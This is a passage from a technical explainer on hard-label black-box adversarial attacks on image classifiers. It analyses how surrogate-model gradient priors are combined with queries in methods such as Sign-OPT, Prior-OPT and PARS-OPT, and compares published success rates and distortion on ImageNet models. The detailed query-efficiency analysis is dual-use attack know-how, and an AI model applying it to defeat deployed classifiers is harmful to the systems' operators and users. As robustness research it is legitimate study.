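| Directions used | Mean distortion at 1,000 queries | At 2,000 | At 5,000 | At 20,000 | Success rate at 20,000 |
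|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only (Sign-OPT) | 53.0 | 42.0 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 61.2% |
| ResNet-50 only | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT only | 41.5 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 11.6% |

The two surrogates together gave a clear advantage in the first 1,000 queries, so their directions contained useful information about the target class. Both surrogate-only attacks then stalled. A version based on Prior-OPT did no better with the ResNet-50, staying at 53.4 from 5,000 queries onwards.

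Extra queries didn't help because these attacks ran out of new directions to try. When tilting along the available surrogate directions no longer shortens the attacked model's ray, the ray stays where it is, so the surrogates give the same gradients at the next step. Random directions are much less accurate individually, but they change at every step.

Geometry gives another possible reason for the stall. Let C be the cosine between the perpendiculars to the two models' boundaries, and let the ray make angles φ and ψ with these perpendiculars. Tilting the ray can only use the part of each perpendicular at right angles to the ray, so the prior accuracy is

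α = (C − cos φ · cos ψ) / (sin φ · sin ψ).

Early in the attack, the ray is nearly at right angles to both perpendiculars, so α is close to C. As the ray shortens, it turns towards both perpendiculars and may come to include all of the direction they share. If C is 0.04 and the ray's cosine with each perpendicular has risen to 0.2, α is zero. A surrogate can therefore be of no further use in improving the current ray, even if its boundary still agrees slightly with the attacked model's.

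These results do not show how much of the stall is due to substitute classes, because the averages combine steps on which the surrogate's ray reached a substitute class with steps on which it reached the real target class. Ma and colleagues suggest that low prior accuracy may be why Prior-OPT, which weights priors in a more resource-intensive way, did worse than Prior-Sign-OPT in targeted attacks. But they use α only in their theoretical analysis, since an attacker cannot compute it without the attacked model's gradient. Researchers who attack a model on their own machine could compute α at every step and compare its values for target and substitute classes.

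### What the 2025 successor changes

Xu and colleagues use the same kind of surrogate gradient in PARS-OPT, the version of their momentum method that includes priors. They credit the margin-loss approach to Ma and colleagues, but their formula for targeted attacks uses the original target class where Ma and colleagues' formula uses the substitute class. They state the gradient relationship only for directions in which the surrogate's ray distance is finite.

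The main paper does not mention a substitute class or any other remedy for an infinite distance. PARS-OPT may still use the earlier procedure, since the two papers link to the same code repository. If it does not, the attack would need another rule for rays that miss the target class, such as leaving out that surrogate for one step.

PARS-OPT measures the surrogate's distance and gradient at the current direction, but estimates the attacked model's gradient at a "lookahead" direction, a blend of the current direction and the accumulated momentum. The surrogate measurements come first because the proportions of the blend depend on how accurate the priors appear to be. The mismatch should matter little when the two directions are close. If the boundary bends sharply between them, or only one of the two rays reaches the target class on the surrogate, the prior may be a poor guide at the lookahead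 direction.

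## How is a surrogate's advice combined with queries to the attacked model?

A surrogate's gradient gives the attacker a direction in which to tilt the ray, but the attacker can't tell from the surrogate alone how good that direction is. The prior accuracy α could be 0.3, 0.003 or even negative, and it can change from one step to the next. The attacker wastes queries by following a poor direction or by guessing at random when the surrogate's direction is good. Some attacks follow a preset rule for how much to rely on the surrogate, while others query the attacked model to find out.

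### Rules set in advance

The Boundary Attack, a hard-label attack from 2018, uses no surrogate. It starts from an image of the target class and repeatedly takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original image constant, then a small step towards the original. If the attacked model still gives the target label, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it tries another random step. Most random steps achieve little, so the attack typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

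Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, made the sideways step less random. Their Biased Boundary Attack (BBA) computes a gradient on the surrogate and removes the part that lies along the line to the original image. It then mixes the rest, η_s, with the random step η:

η_biased = (1 − w)·η + w·η_s.

Both vectors have length 1 before mixing. With w = 0 this is the ordinary Boundary Attack, and with w = 1 the sideways step is a PGD step on the surrogate. Brunner and colleagues recommend a higher w when attacks transfer well between the two models, and found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well.

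Even a moderate w gives the surrogate a lot of influence. Two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space with this many dimensions, so with w = 0.3 the mixed step has a cosine of about 0.39 with the surrogate's direction. Suppose the boundary is flat and the surrogate's direction has a cosine of just 0.01 with the best sideways direction on a 224 × 224 image. About 95% of the mixed steps then lead deeper into the target region, compared with half of the purely random ones. If the cosine is −0.01, about 95% of the mixed steps lead out of the region.

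Brunner and colleagues argue that a poor surrogate can make a transfer-only attack fail completely but only slows BBA down, because the random part of BBA's step still covers other directions. They also warn that a high w does harm if nothing transfers. The calculation above suggests that a moderate w can do harm too, since the formula cannot reverse a direction that points the wrong way. In one of their examples, which turned a cello into a "black stork", the surrogate seemed to make the result worse when it was BBA's only prior.

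BBA can also use two priors that need no surrogate. One replaces independent pixel noise with smooth patterns, which are harder for defences to filter out. The other uses a mask to concentrate the change where the current image still differs most from the original.

SQBA, the method introduced in *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack*, switches between two sources of information:

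direction = β · (surrogate's gradient) + (1 − β) · (estimate from queries).

Both parts have length 1, and β is either 0 or 1. The attack begins with β = 1. It computes several surrogate gradients at points between the original image and an adversarial image made on the surrogate, and chooses the one that leads to the closest image the attacked model still mislabels. When the useful step size becomes small, β changes to 0. The attack then tries about 10√t random changes at step t and averages them, giving each a plus or minus sign according to the attacked model's answer.

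SQBA therefore responds to evidence that the surrogate has stopped helping, which BBA cannot do because its w is constant. But SQBA either follows a slightly helpful surrogate completely or ignores it. The SQBA experiments were all untargeted, and its surrogate gradients lead away from the true class, not towards a chosen one. Park, Miller and McLaughlin acknowledge that the attack still does worse when the surrogate's gradients match the attacked model poorly.

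### What one query can show

To set a better weight, the attacker needs information from the attacked model about each direction. The most direct method is to tilt the ray slightly and measure how much the ray distance changes. For a direction u of length 1 and a small tilt σ, the slope is

(g(θ + σu) − g(θ)) / σ.

Measuring g(θ + σu) requires a binary search, which typically takes tens of queries, according to Ma and colleagues. OPT, an early ray-search attack, measured slopes this way for random directions, so it needed many queries.

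Its successor, Sign-OPT, needs only one query per direction because it finds only whether the distance rises or falls. The attacker already knows the current ray distance g(θ), so it queries the attacked model at the same distance along the tilted ray. If the model returns the target label, the tilted ray has already entered the target region, so the tilt shortened the distance and the sign is −1. Otherwise, the sign is +1.

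In the earlier two-dimensional example, the ray (1, 0) met the boundary at a distance of 3.33. Suppose that boundary belongs to the attacked model. Tilting the ray to (1, 0.01) puts the point at that distance just inside the target region, so the sign is −1, while tilting it to (1, −0.01) puts the point just outside. Each answer implies the other, so the attacker needs only one query and can reverse the tilt if the point lies outside.

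Sign-OPT does this for q random directions u₁, …, u_q and adds them up, each multiplied by its sign. The sum v approximates the gradient, so the attacker tilts the ray the opposite way. Ma and colleagues analyse a version in which the random directions are all perpendicular to one another. Let βᵢ be the cosine between uᵢ and the true gradient. The signs make every contribution positive, and v has length √q, so the cosine between v and the true gradient is

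γ = (|β₁| + … + |β_q|) / √q.

Squaring the sum gives q squared terms, which average 1/d each, and q(q − 1) products of two different terms, which average 2/(πd) each. The expected squared cosine is therefore

E[γ²] = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1).

The squared cosine is a useful measure because, on a smooth function, the guaranteed reduction from a well-chosen step is proportional to it. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and q = 200, the signs give a squared cosine of 0.042. Exact slopes in the same 200 directions would give q/d, or 0.065. Using only the signs therefore lowers the squared cosine by about a third, but it takes far fewer queries. If measuring each slope takes a binary search of 20 queries, an attacker with 200 queries could measure only ten slopes, for a squared cosine of about 0.003.

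Random directions are much less effective on larger images. On an ImageNet image with d = 150,528, the same 200 queries give an expected squared cosine of 0.00085, or a cosine of about 0.029. In 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues found cosines of 0.03 to 0.04 between the gradients of different ResNets. They did not compare gradients of the ray distance, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a surrogate similar to the attacked model could plausibly provide as much information without any queries as 200 queries in random directions.

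### Measuring the weight of each prior

Suppose the attacker has s priors from different surrogates and q − s random directions. It can combine these vectors to build any direction in the subspace they span, and the one that best matches the true gradient is the gradient's projection onto that subspace. If the vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the attacker can calculate the projection by multiplying each vector by the slope in its direction and adding the results.

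Surrogate gradients are seldom perpendicular to one another, because similar models share some errors and some useful information. Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation removes the overlap by taking the vectors one at a time, subtracting the parts that lie along earlier vectors, and rescaling what remains to length 1. The surrogate gradients are processed before the random directions, so the random directions cover only what the gradients leave out.

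A second surrogate helps more if it differs from the first. For example, suppose two surrogate gradients have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient. After Gram-Schmidt, the first still has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, but the second has only 0.033. Together they reach a squared cosine of 0.011, hardly more than the 0.010 of the first alone. Two perpendicular surrogate gradients, each with a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, would reach 0.020.

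Ma and colleagues propose two ways to approximate the projection with few queries. Prior-Sign-OPT treats the priors like random directions, using one query to find the sign of each and giving them all equal weight. This costs no more than Sign-OPT. Prior-OPT measures the slope along each prior but uses only signs for the random directions. One step of Prior-OPT works like this:

1. Compute a gradient on each surrogate at its own boundary, which takes no queries to the attacked model.
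2. Apply Gram-Schmidt to the priors and random directions, to get priors p₁, …, p_s and random directions u₁, …, u_{q−s}.
3. Use one query for the sign of each random direction, add the signed directions together, and rescale the sum to length 1.
4. Use binary searches on the attacked model to measure the slope along each prior and along the combined random direction.
5. Multiply each of these s + 1 directions by its slope and add the results to estimate the gradient.
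6. Shorten the estimate if it exceeds a set length, search for a good step size on the attacked model, and tilt the ray.

The measured slope along a prior equals α times the length of the true gradient, so a prior with α = 0.3 gets 100 times the weight of one with α = 0.003, and a prior with a negative α is reversed. The attacker doesn't need to know α. Shortening the estimate in the last step protects against very large slopes, which could arise if a tiny tilt makes the ray meet a different part of the target region.

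The random directions also let the attack continue when all the priors are useless. With one prior, q = 200 and d = 3,072, the expected cosine is at least 0.203, compared with 0.204 for Sign-OPT. If an attack used only surrogate directions, its expected cosine could fall to zero.

### How accurate the combined direction is

Ma and colleagues derive the accuracy of Prior-OPT from Pythagoras' theorem. The priors and the combined random direction are perpendicular, so their squared cosines with the true gradient add up. Let A be the sum of α² over the s priors after Gram-Schmidt. The priors account for a share A of the squared gradient, and the random directions search for the remaining 1 − A in a space with d − s dimensions:

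E[γ²] = A + (1 − A) · (1/(d − s)) · (2(q − s − 1)/π + 1).

The formula assumes that the ray distance changes linearly over each tiny tilt and that the attacked model always gives the same answer to the same image. The table shows the expected squared cosine with one prior and q = 200.

| Image | Prior accuracy α | Sign-OPT (no prior) | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
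| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.281 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.0024 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0108 |

The same prior helps far more on a large image. With α = 0.1, Prior-OPT's squared cosine is about a fifth higher than Sign-OPT's on CIFAR-10 and almost 13 times as high on ImageNet. The prior adds 0.01 in both cases, but the random directions contribute much less on ImageNet's larger images.

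Prior-Sign-OPT improves much less, and a perfect prior makes it worse than Sign-OPT on CIFAR-10. With one prior, its expected cosine is

E[γ] = (1/√q) · (|α| + (q − 1)·c·√(1 − α²)),

where c, the average absolute cosine between a random direction and any fixed one, is close to √(2/(πd)). If α is 1, the true gradient lies exactly along the prior and at right angles to all 199 random directions. Their signs then contain no useful information, but each random direction still has the same weight as the prior. The cosine falls to 1/√200, or 0.07, compared with 0.20 for Sign-OPT.

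For these settings, Ma and colleagues calculate that Prior-Sign-OPT has a higher expected cosine than Sign-OPT only if |α| is between about 0.014 and 0.611. The gain is largest around α = 0.33, where the cosine rises only from 0.204 to 0.215. A prior that is very good in theory can therefore be wasted if the attacker weights it the same as every random direction.

The upper limit disappears on larger images. A perfect prior makes Prior-Sign-OPT worse than Sign-OPT only if q exceeds √(πd/2), which is about 69 for CIFAR-10 and 486 for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. Ma and colleagues use q = 200 for both datasets. On ImageNet, Prior-Sign-OPT would lose much of a perfect prior's value but would still reach a cosine of 0.07, compared with 0.029 for Sign-OPT.

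### How good a prior has to be

To find the point at which Prior-OPT becomes more accurate than Sign-OPT, write C₁ for Sign-OPT's expected squared cosine, and C₂ for the factor that multiplies 1 − A in Prior-OPT's. Prior-OPT is more accurate if

A + (1 − A)·C₂ > C₁, or A > (C₁ − C₂)/(1 − C₂).

When q is much smaller than d, the denominator is close to 1 and the numerator is close to 2s/(πd). The condition is therefore roughly

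Σ αᵢ² > 2s/(πd).

Each prior replaces one random direction, and one more random direction would add 2/(πd) to the squared cosine. With one prior, the threshold for α is about 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues conclude that the condition is easy to meet.

However, the comparison gives both methods the same number of directions, not the same number of queries. If each binary search takes k queries, Prior-OPT needs q − s + (s + 1)k queries to estimate a gradient, whereas Sign-OPT needs q. With one prior, q = 200 and k = 20, that is 239 against 200. Sign-OPT could use the other 39 queries to test more random directions. At equal cost, the condition becomes roughly

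Σ αᵢ² > 2(s + 1)k/(πd).

With one prior and k = 20, α must now exceed about 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on ImageNet. In the 2016 comparison of gradients, the ResNet pairs were well above this stricter ImageNet threshold, but the other pairs, at 0.01 to 0.02, were close to it.

Prior-Sign-OPT needs no extra binary searches, so it is a better choice when the priors are weak. With the same number of queries on ImageNet, Prior-OPT gives the more accurate direction only when α is above about 0.015. Ma and colleagues report that Prior-Sign-OPT overtakes Prior-OPT in longer targeted attacks. One possible reason is low prior accuracy, since α could easily fall below such a threshold as more surrogate rays miss the target class. An attacker could start with Prior-OPT and switch to Prior-Sign-OPT once the measured slopes along the priors become small, although neither algorithm includes such a rule.

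Using more random directions (a larger q) makes the estimate at each step more accurate but leaves fewer steps for the same query budget. In untargeted attacks by Prior-OPT on Swin, a smaller q worked better early in the attack but worse later. A rough direction is probably enough when the ray is far from its best position, while finer adjustments need more accuracy.

### Adding momentum

Xu and colleagues use the same kind of gradient estimate as Prior-OPT, but measure it at different points and use it differently. They call their method ARS-OPT without a surrogate and PARS-OPT with one or more. Both are based on Nesterov's accelerated gradient, an optimisation technique that uses the direction of earlier steps to choose where to measure the next gradient.

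The attack keeps track of two directions: θ, the current ray, and m, which accumulates the gradients from earlier steps. They start out equal. At each step, the attack

1. blends them into a lookahead direction, θ̃ = (1 − a)·θ + a·m, where a is between 0 and 1
2. makes two gradient estimates, g₁ and g₂, at θ̃
3. updates both directions, with θ_new = θ̃ − g₁/L and m_new = m − (ζ/a)·g₂.

L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient changes as θ changes, and ζ controls the momentum step. The algorithm recalculates a at each step from ζ and the earlier values of a. Prior-OPT searches for its step size on the attacked model, but this algorithm uses a fixed L instead.

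Both estimates come from the same measurements but scale them differently. Prior-OPT uses the first, g₁, which on average points in the right direction but is too short, because a projection onto 200 random directions captures only a small part of the gradient. In ARS-OPT with d = 3,072 and q = 200, its average is 0.042 times the true gradient. The second, g₂, corrects this by multiplying the random part by 1/0.042, or about 24. On ImageNet the factor is nearly 1,200. In PARS-OPT, the parts along the priors need no correction, because the attack measures the slope along each prior directly.

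The correction makes g₂ unbiased, meaning its average equals the true gradient. It also magnifies the random errors, so a single g₂ would be unreliable for a full step. Momentum adds up many estimates, so some of these errors cancel out. If the attack used g₁ for the momentum as well, the random part would be too short at every step, and averaging would not correct it.

PARS-OPT also uses the measurements to estimate the share of the gradient's squared length that its priors account for. Xu and colleagues call this share D, and it is the sum of α² in Prior-OPT's formula. For example, suppose that on a CIFAR-10 image the slope is 0.5 along the prior and 1 along the combined random direction. The prior contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to the squared length. The random direction captures on average about 0.041 of the remaining squared length, so the remainder is about 1²/0.041, or 24. The prior's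 share is then about 0.25/(0.25 + 24), or 0.01, which suggests that α is about 0.1.

A larger D makes ζ larger, so the attack takes longer momentum steps when the priors seem good. The estimate of D is imperfect because the algorithm measures the prior's slopes at the current ray but takes the total length of the gradient from the previous step. With s surrogates, each step also needs at least 2s + 2 extra binary searches: s to estimate D, one to find the lookahead ray's own distance, and s + 1 to measure the slopes there. With one surrogate, q = 200 and 20 queries per search, a step uses about 280 queries, so a budget of 20,000 queries would allow about 70 steps.

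Another version, marked "-S", draws the random directions from a space of 3 × 56 × 56 numbers, which has one-sixteenth as many dimensions as a full 224 × 224 image. If most of the true gradient lies within this space, the squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient is up to 16 times as large on average. A surrogate's direction then has to be more accurate to be worth using. Like BBA's smooth patterns, the smaller space is a prior about images in general and needs no surrogate.

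### What the faster convergence rate assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of PARS-OPT, the expected gap between the current ray distance and the shortest one shrinks at a rate of O(1/T²) after T steps. For Sign-OPT, they prove a rate of O((ln T)/T). Going from 40 steps to 80 would cut the first rate to a quarter, but the second only to about 59%. Both rates leave out constants, which could matter a lot in an attack of only 70 steps.

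A better prior improves the bound for PARS-OPT by increasing ζ. If ζ stays constant, the number of steps needed to reach a given gap is roughly proportional to 1/√ζ. With d = 3,072 and q = 200, a prior with α = 0.5 makes √ζ about three times as large as in ARS-OPT, so the bound guarantees the same gap in about a third of the steps. With α = 0.1, √ζ is only 11% larger, and the extra binary searches could easily cancel the gain.

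The proof requires the ray distance to be smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate low points). No useful ray distance can strictly meet this condition. A smooth convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. If the ray distance has a slope anywhere, the tangent plane there rises without limit in some direction. But making θ longer does not change the ray distance, so the plane eventually rises above it, which contradicts convexity. The ray distance can therefore meet the condition only if it is the same in every direction, and then there is no better direction to search for.

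The condition can still hold if θ varies only within a limited range of directions. In the two-dimensional example, the distance is convex if the first number in θ stays at 1 and the second goes from 0 to 1.33, where the ray is shortest. The theorem may therefore describe the search fairly well near a good solution with a smooth boundary. It describes a full targeted attack less well, because the attack starts far away and the distance may have several local minima, as the qFool attacks from different sunflower photographs suggested.

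## How much do priors help in targeted attacks?

In published tests, surrogate priors make a targeted hard-label attack faster over the first few thousand queries. Whether that advantage lasts depends on how the attack uses them. Prior-Sign-OPT, which counts each prior as one vote among 200, is still ahead of Sign-OPT after 20,000 queries. Prior-OPT, which measures how much weight to give each prior, starts better but loses most or all of its lead. The attack with the lowest final distortion in these tests uses no surrogate.

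### How the tests worked

Ma and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. For an image of class y, the target was always class y + 1, and every method started from the same training photograph of that target class.

Each attack could use up to 20,000 queries. The distortion limit for success, √(0.001·d), is 12.3 for most of the attacked models and 16.4 for Inception-v4, whose input images are larger (299 × 299 pixels). The surrogates were Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for attacks on Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT for attacks on transformers. Xu and colleagues used the same design in their tests on Inception-v4 and Swin.

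### An early lead on GC ViT

The most complete targeted results are for GC ViT, a transformer. The table shows how many of the 1,000 attacks had succeeded at each stage. The methods that use priors used two surrogates.

| Queries | Sign-OPT (no prior) | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 1.9% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 5,000 | 8.5% | 15.8% | 24.7% |
| 10,000 | 30.2% | 40.2% | 41.0% |
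| 15,000 | 48.8% | 57.1% | 53.5% |
| 20,000 | 61.2% | 66.0% | 60.7% |

After 5,000 queries, Prior-OPT succeeded almost three times as often as Sign-OPT. Based on interpolation between the reported results, Sign-OPT needed about 8,900 queries to reach the same rate, so the priors reduced the number of queries needed by roughly 3,900. By 20,000 queries, the priors no longer gave an advantage.

Prior-Sign-OPT's advantage was smaller but lasted longer. Sign-OPT needed about 6,900 queries to match the success rate Prior-Sign-OPT had at 5,000 queries, and Prior-Sign-OPT reached Sign-OPT's final rate of 61.2% after about 17,300 queries.

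With 1,000 images per method, the difference between two success rates near 60% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Prior-OPT's final deficit of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance. Prior-Sign-OPT's lead of 4.8 points is probably real, and the 16-point gap at 5,000 queries certainly is. This calculation treats the two sets of images as independent, but the methods attacked the same images, so an image-by-image comparison would probably be more precise.

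Much of the early gain depended on the second surrogate. With only the ResNet-50, Prior-OPT succeeded on 14.2% of images after 5,000 queries, compared with 24.7% when it also used ConViT. ConViT is a transformer, like the attacked GC ViT, so their decision boundaries may be more similar.

### What the priors achieve alone

The attacks on GC ViT that used only surrogate directions soon stopped improving. With two surrogates, the success rate never exceeded 12.7% for the version based on Prior-OPT or 11.6% for the one based on Prior-Sign-OPT.

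However, both were well ahead after the first 1,000 queries, having succeeded on 9.7% and 8.6% of images, compared with 2.6% for the full Prior-OPT. This is probably because each of their steps takes fewer queries. If a binary search takes 20 queries, the full Prior-OPT with two surrogates uses 258 queries on each gradient estimate, so 1,000 queries allow fewer than four steps. Without the 198 random directions, an estimate needs at most about 60 queries.

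An attacker might therefore do best to follow the surrogates alone until progress stops, and only then add random directions. Ma and colleagues did not test this combination. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes a similar scheme for attackers who can see scores. Its method, GFCS, tries surrogate loss gradients first and, if they fail, other directions computed from the surrogate. Many attacks succeeded within about ten queries, almost entirely through the loss gradients. A smaller group needed the fallback, and removing it raised the failure rate. The paper concludes that researchers usually rely on transfer too little, but that using loss gradients alone relies on it too much.

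### Results on other models

The results of the same three methods vary with the attacked model. The table shows mean distortion after 2,000 and 20,000 queries, again with two surrogates.

| Attacked model | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 65.2 → 16.3 | 49.4 → 10.8 | 42.6 → 18.0 |
| ViT | 41.9 → 8.3 | 38.4 → 7.5 | 40.0 → 12.7 |
| GC ViT | 42.0 → 13.2 | 39.5 → 11.4 | 36.1 → 12.7 |
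| Swin | 44.9 → 20.0 | 43.2 → 17.9 | 39.6 → 18.3 |

Priors made the largest lasting difference on Inception-v4. With two surrogates, Prior-Sign-OPT reached a mean distortion of 16.7 after 10,000 queries, close to the 16.3 that Sign-OPT reached after 20,000, so the surrogates roughly halved the number of queries needed.

On the same model, Prior-OPT led early, but Sign-OPT later overtook it. With one surrogate, Prior-OPT's mean distortion after 2,000 queries was 49.84, compared with 65.20 for Sign-OPT. It was still slightly ahead at 10,000 queries, but by 20,000 its distortion was 19.80, compared with 16.28 for Sign-OPT. A second surrogate delayed the reversal until after 15,000 queries.

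On the ViT, Prior-OPT was already behind Sign-OPT at 5,000 queries. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate worsened its final distortion from 11.1 with the ResNet-50 alone to 12.7. ConViT had helped a great deal against GC ViT, so sharing an architecture type with the target does not guarantee a useful prior.

Ma and colleagues conclude that in targeted attacks, Prior-OPT is better than Prior-Sign-OPT below 5,000 queries and worse later. But with two surrogates, the crossover came before 2,000 queries on the ViT, between 4,000 and 6,000 on Inception-v4, just after 10,000 on GC ViT, and after 15,000 on Swin, so an attacker could not have chosen the better method from the query budget alone.

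Measuring the weight of each prior did not always work better than setting it in advance, either. On Swin, the Biased Boundary Attack (BBA), which uses a fixed weight, had lower distortion with only a ResNet-50 surrogate than Prior-OPT had with two surrogates, at every query budget that Xu and colleagues list. After 20,000 queries, BBA's distortion was 16.0 and Prior-OPT's was 18.3. Prior-OPT did better on Inception-v4. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the only surrogate, it finished at 19.8 and BBA at 22.6.

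### Better searches need priors less

PARS-OPT adds momentum to the search, and PARS-OPT-S also draws the random directions from a smaller space of smooth patterns. ARS-OPT and ARS-OPT-S are their counterparts without surrogates, so the tests by Xu and colleagues show what the priors add to a stronger attack. The table gives mean distortion after 2,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Method | Surrogates | Inception-v4 | Swin |
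|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT | None | 65.5 → 12.7 | 38.9 → 7.0 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 43.9 → 12.3 | 36.5 → 6.9 |
| ARS-OPT-S | None | 59.2 → 7.4 | 34.8 → 3.8 |
| PARS-OPT-S | Two | 55.3 → 8.3 | 37.1 → 4.8 |

With momentum alone, two priors reduced distortion on Inception-v4 by a third at 2,000 queries but by only 3% at 20,000. A single prior slightly increased the final distortion, to 13.7. In the smaller space, priors did not help on Swin at any listed budget. ARS-OPT-S reached a final distortion of 3.79, the lowest of any method in the targeted tests on that model, while PARS-OPT-S reached 4.30 with one surrogate and 4.80 with two.

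The queries spent measuring the priors can account for this loss. If a binary search takes 20 queries, each step of PARS-OPT-S with two surrogates uses about 318 queries, compared with 240 for ARS-OPT-S. PARS-OPT-S therefore takes about as many steps in 20,000 queries as ARS-OPT-S does in 15,000. After 15,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S had a distortion of 5.2 on Swin and 9.9 on Inception-v4, both higher than the final figures for PARS-OPT-S. The priors apparently still gave better directions, but they did not save enough steps to make up for the extra queries.

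Changing the search also lowered distortion far more than adding surrogates did. On Swin, two priors lowered Sign-OPT's final distortion from 20.0 to 17.9, whereas momentum lowered it to 7.0 without a surrogate. QEBA, a 2020 attack that searches a smaller space, finished at 8.9 with no surrogate prior in these tests. An attacker with a large query budget would therefore gain more from an efficient search than from the priors tested so far.

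### Untargeted attacks gain more

The comparison between untargeted and targeted attacks is cleanest on GC ViT, because Ma and colleagues used the same method and the same two surrogates for both. In untargeted attacks, Prior-OPT's distortion was 55% lower than Sign-OPT's after 2,000 queries and 48% lower after 10,000. In targeted attacks, it was only 14% lower at both points.

All the attacks were untargeted, and the largest gain was against CLIP. Ma and colleagues turned this image-and-text model into a classifier by giving it a text prompt for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and labeling each image with the class whose prompt matched it best. The surrogates were five ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so they differed from CLIP in training method and data.

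| Surrogates used by Prior-OPT | Success after 10,000 queries | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 19.4% | 35.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.4% | 18.2 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 73.4% | 10.4 |
| Those two and CrossViT | 79.5% | 8.6 |
| Those three and MaxViT | 87.3% | 6.6 |
| Those four and ViT | 89.8% | 5.7 |

This result shows that a surrogate can provide useful directions even when its training was very different from the attacked model's. But two features of the test probably enlarged the gain. Sign-OPT made almost no progress after its first few thousand queries, which left unusual room for improvement. The test also used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates labelled correctly, which favours agreement between the models.

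In untargeted attacks with all five surrogates, Prior-Sign-OPT succeeded on 59.3% of images, about 30 percentage points less than Prior-OPT, because the two methods weight the priors differently. In the later stages of targeted attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT does better than Prior-OPT. Prior-OPT's measurements take more queries, which is worthwhile when priors are accurate, so this reversal suggests that priors are less accurate in targeted attacks.

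Ma and colleagues found that SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT did best in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, so Prior-OPT does not have a large advantage in every untargeted attack. This is consistent with their theory, in which the same prior helps less on small images.

### Why the gain fades

Ma and colleagues say a "plausible explanation" for Prior-OPT's weaker results in targeted attacks is that, when prior accuracy is low, the binary searches that measure each prior's weight use more queries than their benefit justifies.

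A rough calculation can test whether this is enough. Suppose both priors become worthless after 10,000 queries. In theory, Prior-OPT would then progress like Sign-OPT but at about 78% of the speed, because it needs 258 queries instead of 200 for each gradient estimate. The prediction in the table starts at Prior-OPT's actual distortion after 10,000 queries and follows Sign-OPT's measured progress from the same distortion at this slower speed. On three of the models, this requires a short extrapolation beyond Sign-OPT's last result.

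| Attacked model | Prior-OPT at 10,000 queries | Predicted at 20,000 | Actual at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC ViT | 16.8 | about 13 | 12.7 |
| Swin | 21.5 | about 19 | 18.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 21.4 | about 15 | 18.0 |
| ViT | 17.1 | about 10 | 12.7 |

On GC ViT and Swin, useless priors and the extra queries they require would be enough to explain the slowdown. On Inception-v4 and the ViT, Prior-OPT did worse than this explanation predicts. Even if each binary search took 40 queries, the predictions for these two models would change only to about 16 and 11. Something else must have slowed the attack on them, such as a worse position on the boundary or a bad choice of weights.

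A worse position could be a local minimum, where no small tilt of the ray shortens it even though a much shorter ray exists elsewhere. Xu and colleagues think ARS-OPT-S does so well because looking ahead stabilises the search and makes it less likely to get trapped in local minima. They do not say that priors lead an attack into local minima, but this is a reasonable conjecture, because Prior-OPT's quick early steps follow a few surrogate directions and may commit the attack to one part of the boundary. The harm that the second surrogate did on the ViT fits this conjecture but does not establish it.

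If the ray distance changes abruptly, one prior's measured slope could be so large that its weight dominates the estimate. Shortening the estimate afterwards limits the size of the step but doesn't change its direction. In Prior-Sign-OPT, the same prior would be only one of 200 votes. This might explain why Prior-Sign-OPT keeps its advantage on Inception-v4 and the ViT, but neither paper tests this explanation.

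Substitute classes could also explain the fading gain, since only targeted attacks need them. Ma and colleagues say in their conference slides that priors are "more difficult to obtain" in targeted attacks. They do not attribute the fading gain to substitute classes or report how often their attacks used one.

The gain can also fade in untargeted attacks, which use no substitute class. With a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, Prior-OPT's untargeted attacks on the ViT had a mean distortion of 22.7 after 2,000 queries, compared with 25.3 for Sign-OPT. By 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT was ahead, with 4.6 to Prior-OPT's 5.2. When ConViT replaced the ResNet-50, Prior-OPT kept its lead and finished at 3.8. A poorly matched surrogate can therefore produce the same pattern, and a bad substitute class may be one way a surrogate becomes poorly matched.

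The pattern also appeared when Ma and colleagues measured distortion by the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞). In untargeted attacks on GC ViT with two surrogates, Prior-OPT had lower distortion than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (0.305 against 0.434, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1) but higher distortion after 10,000 (0.122 against 0.098). Prior-Sign-OPT finished lowest, at 0.079. With Euclidean distortion, Prior-OPT had kept a large lead on the same model with the same surrogates, so how much a prior helps also depends on which measure of distortion the attack minimises.

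Prior accuracy may also fall because the attack is succeeding. Once the ray includes everything the two models' boundaries share, the surrogate can't improve it further. No one has shown that this happens in these attacks. It should also affect untargeted attacks, where Prior-OPT often keeps its lead, so it probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of attack.

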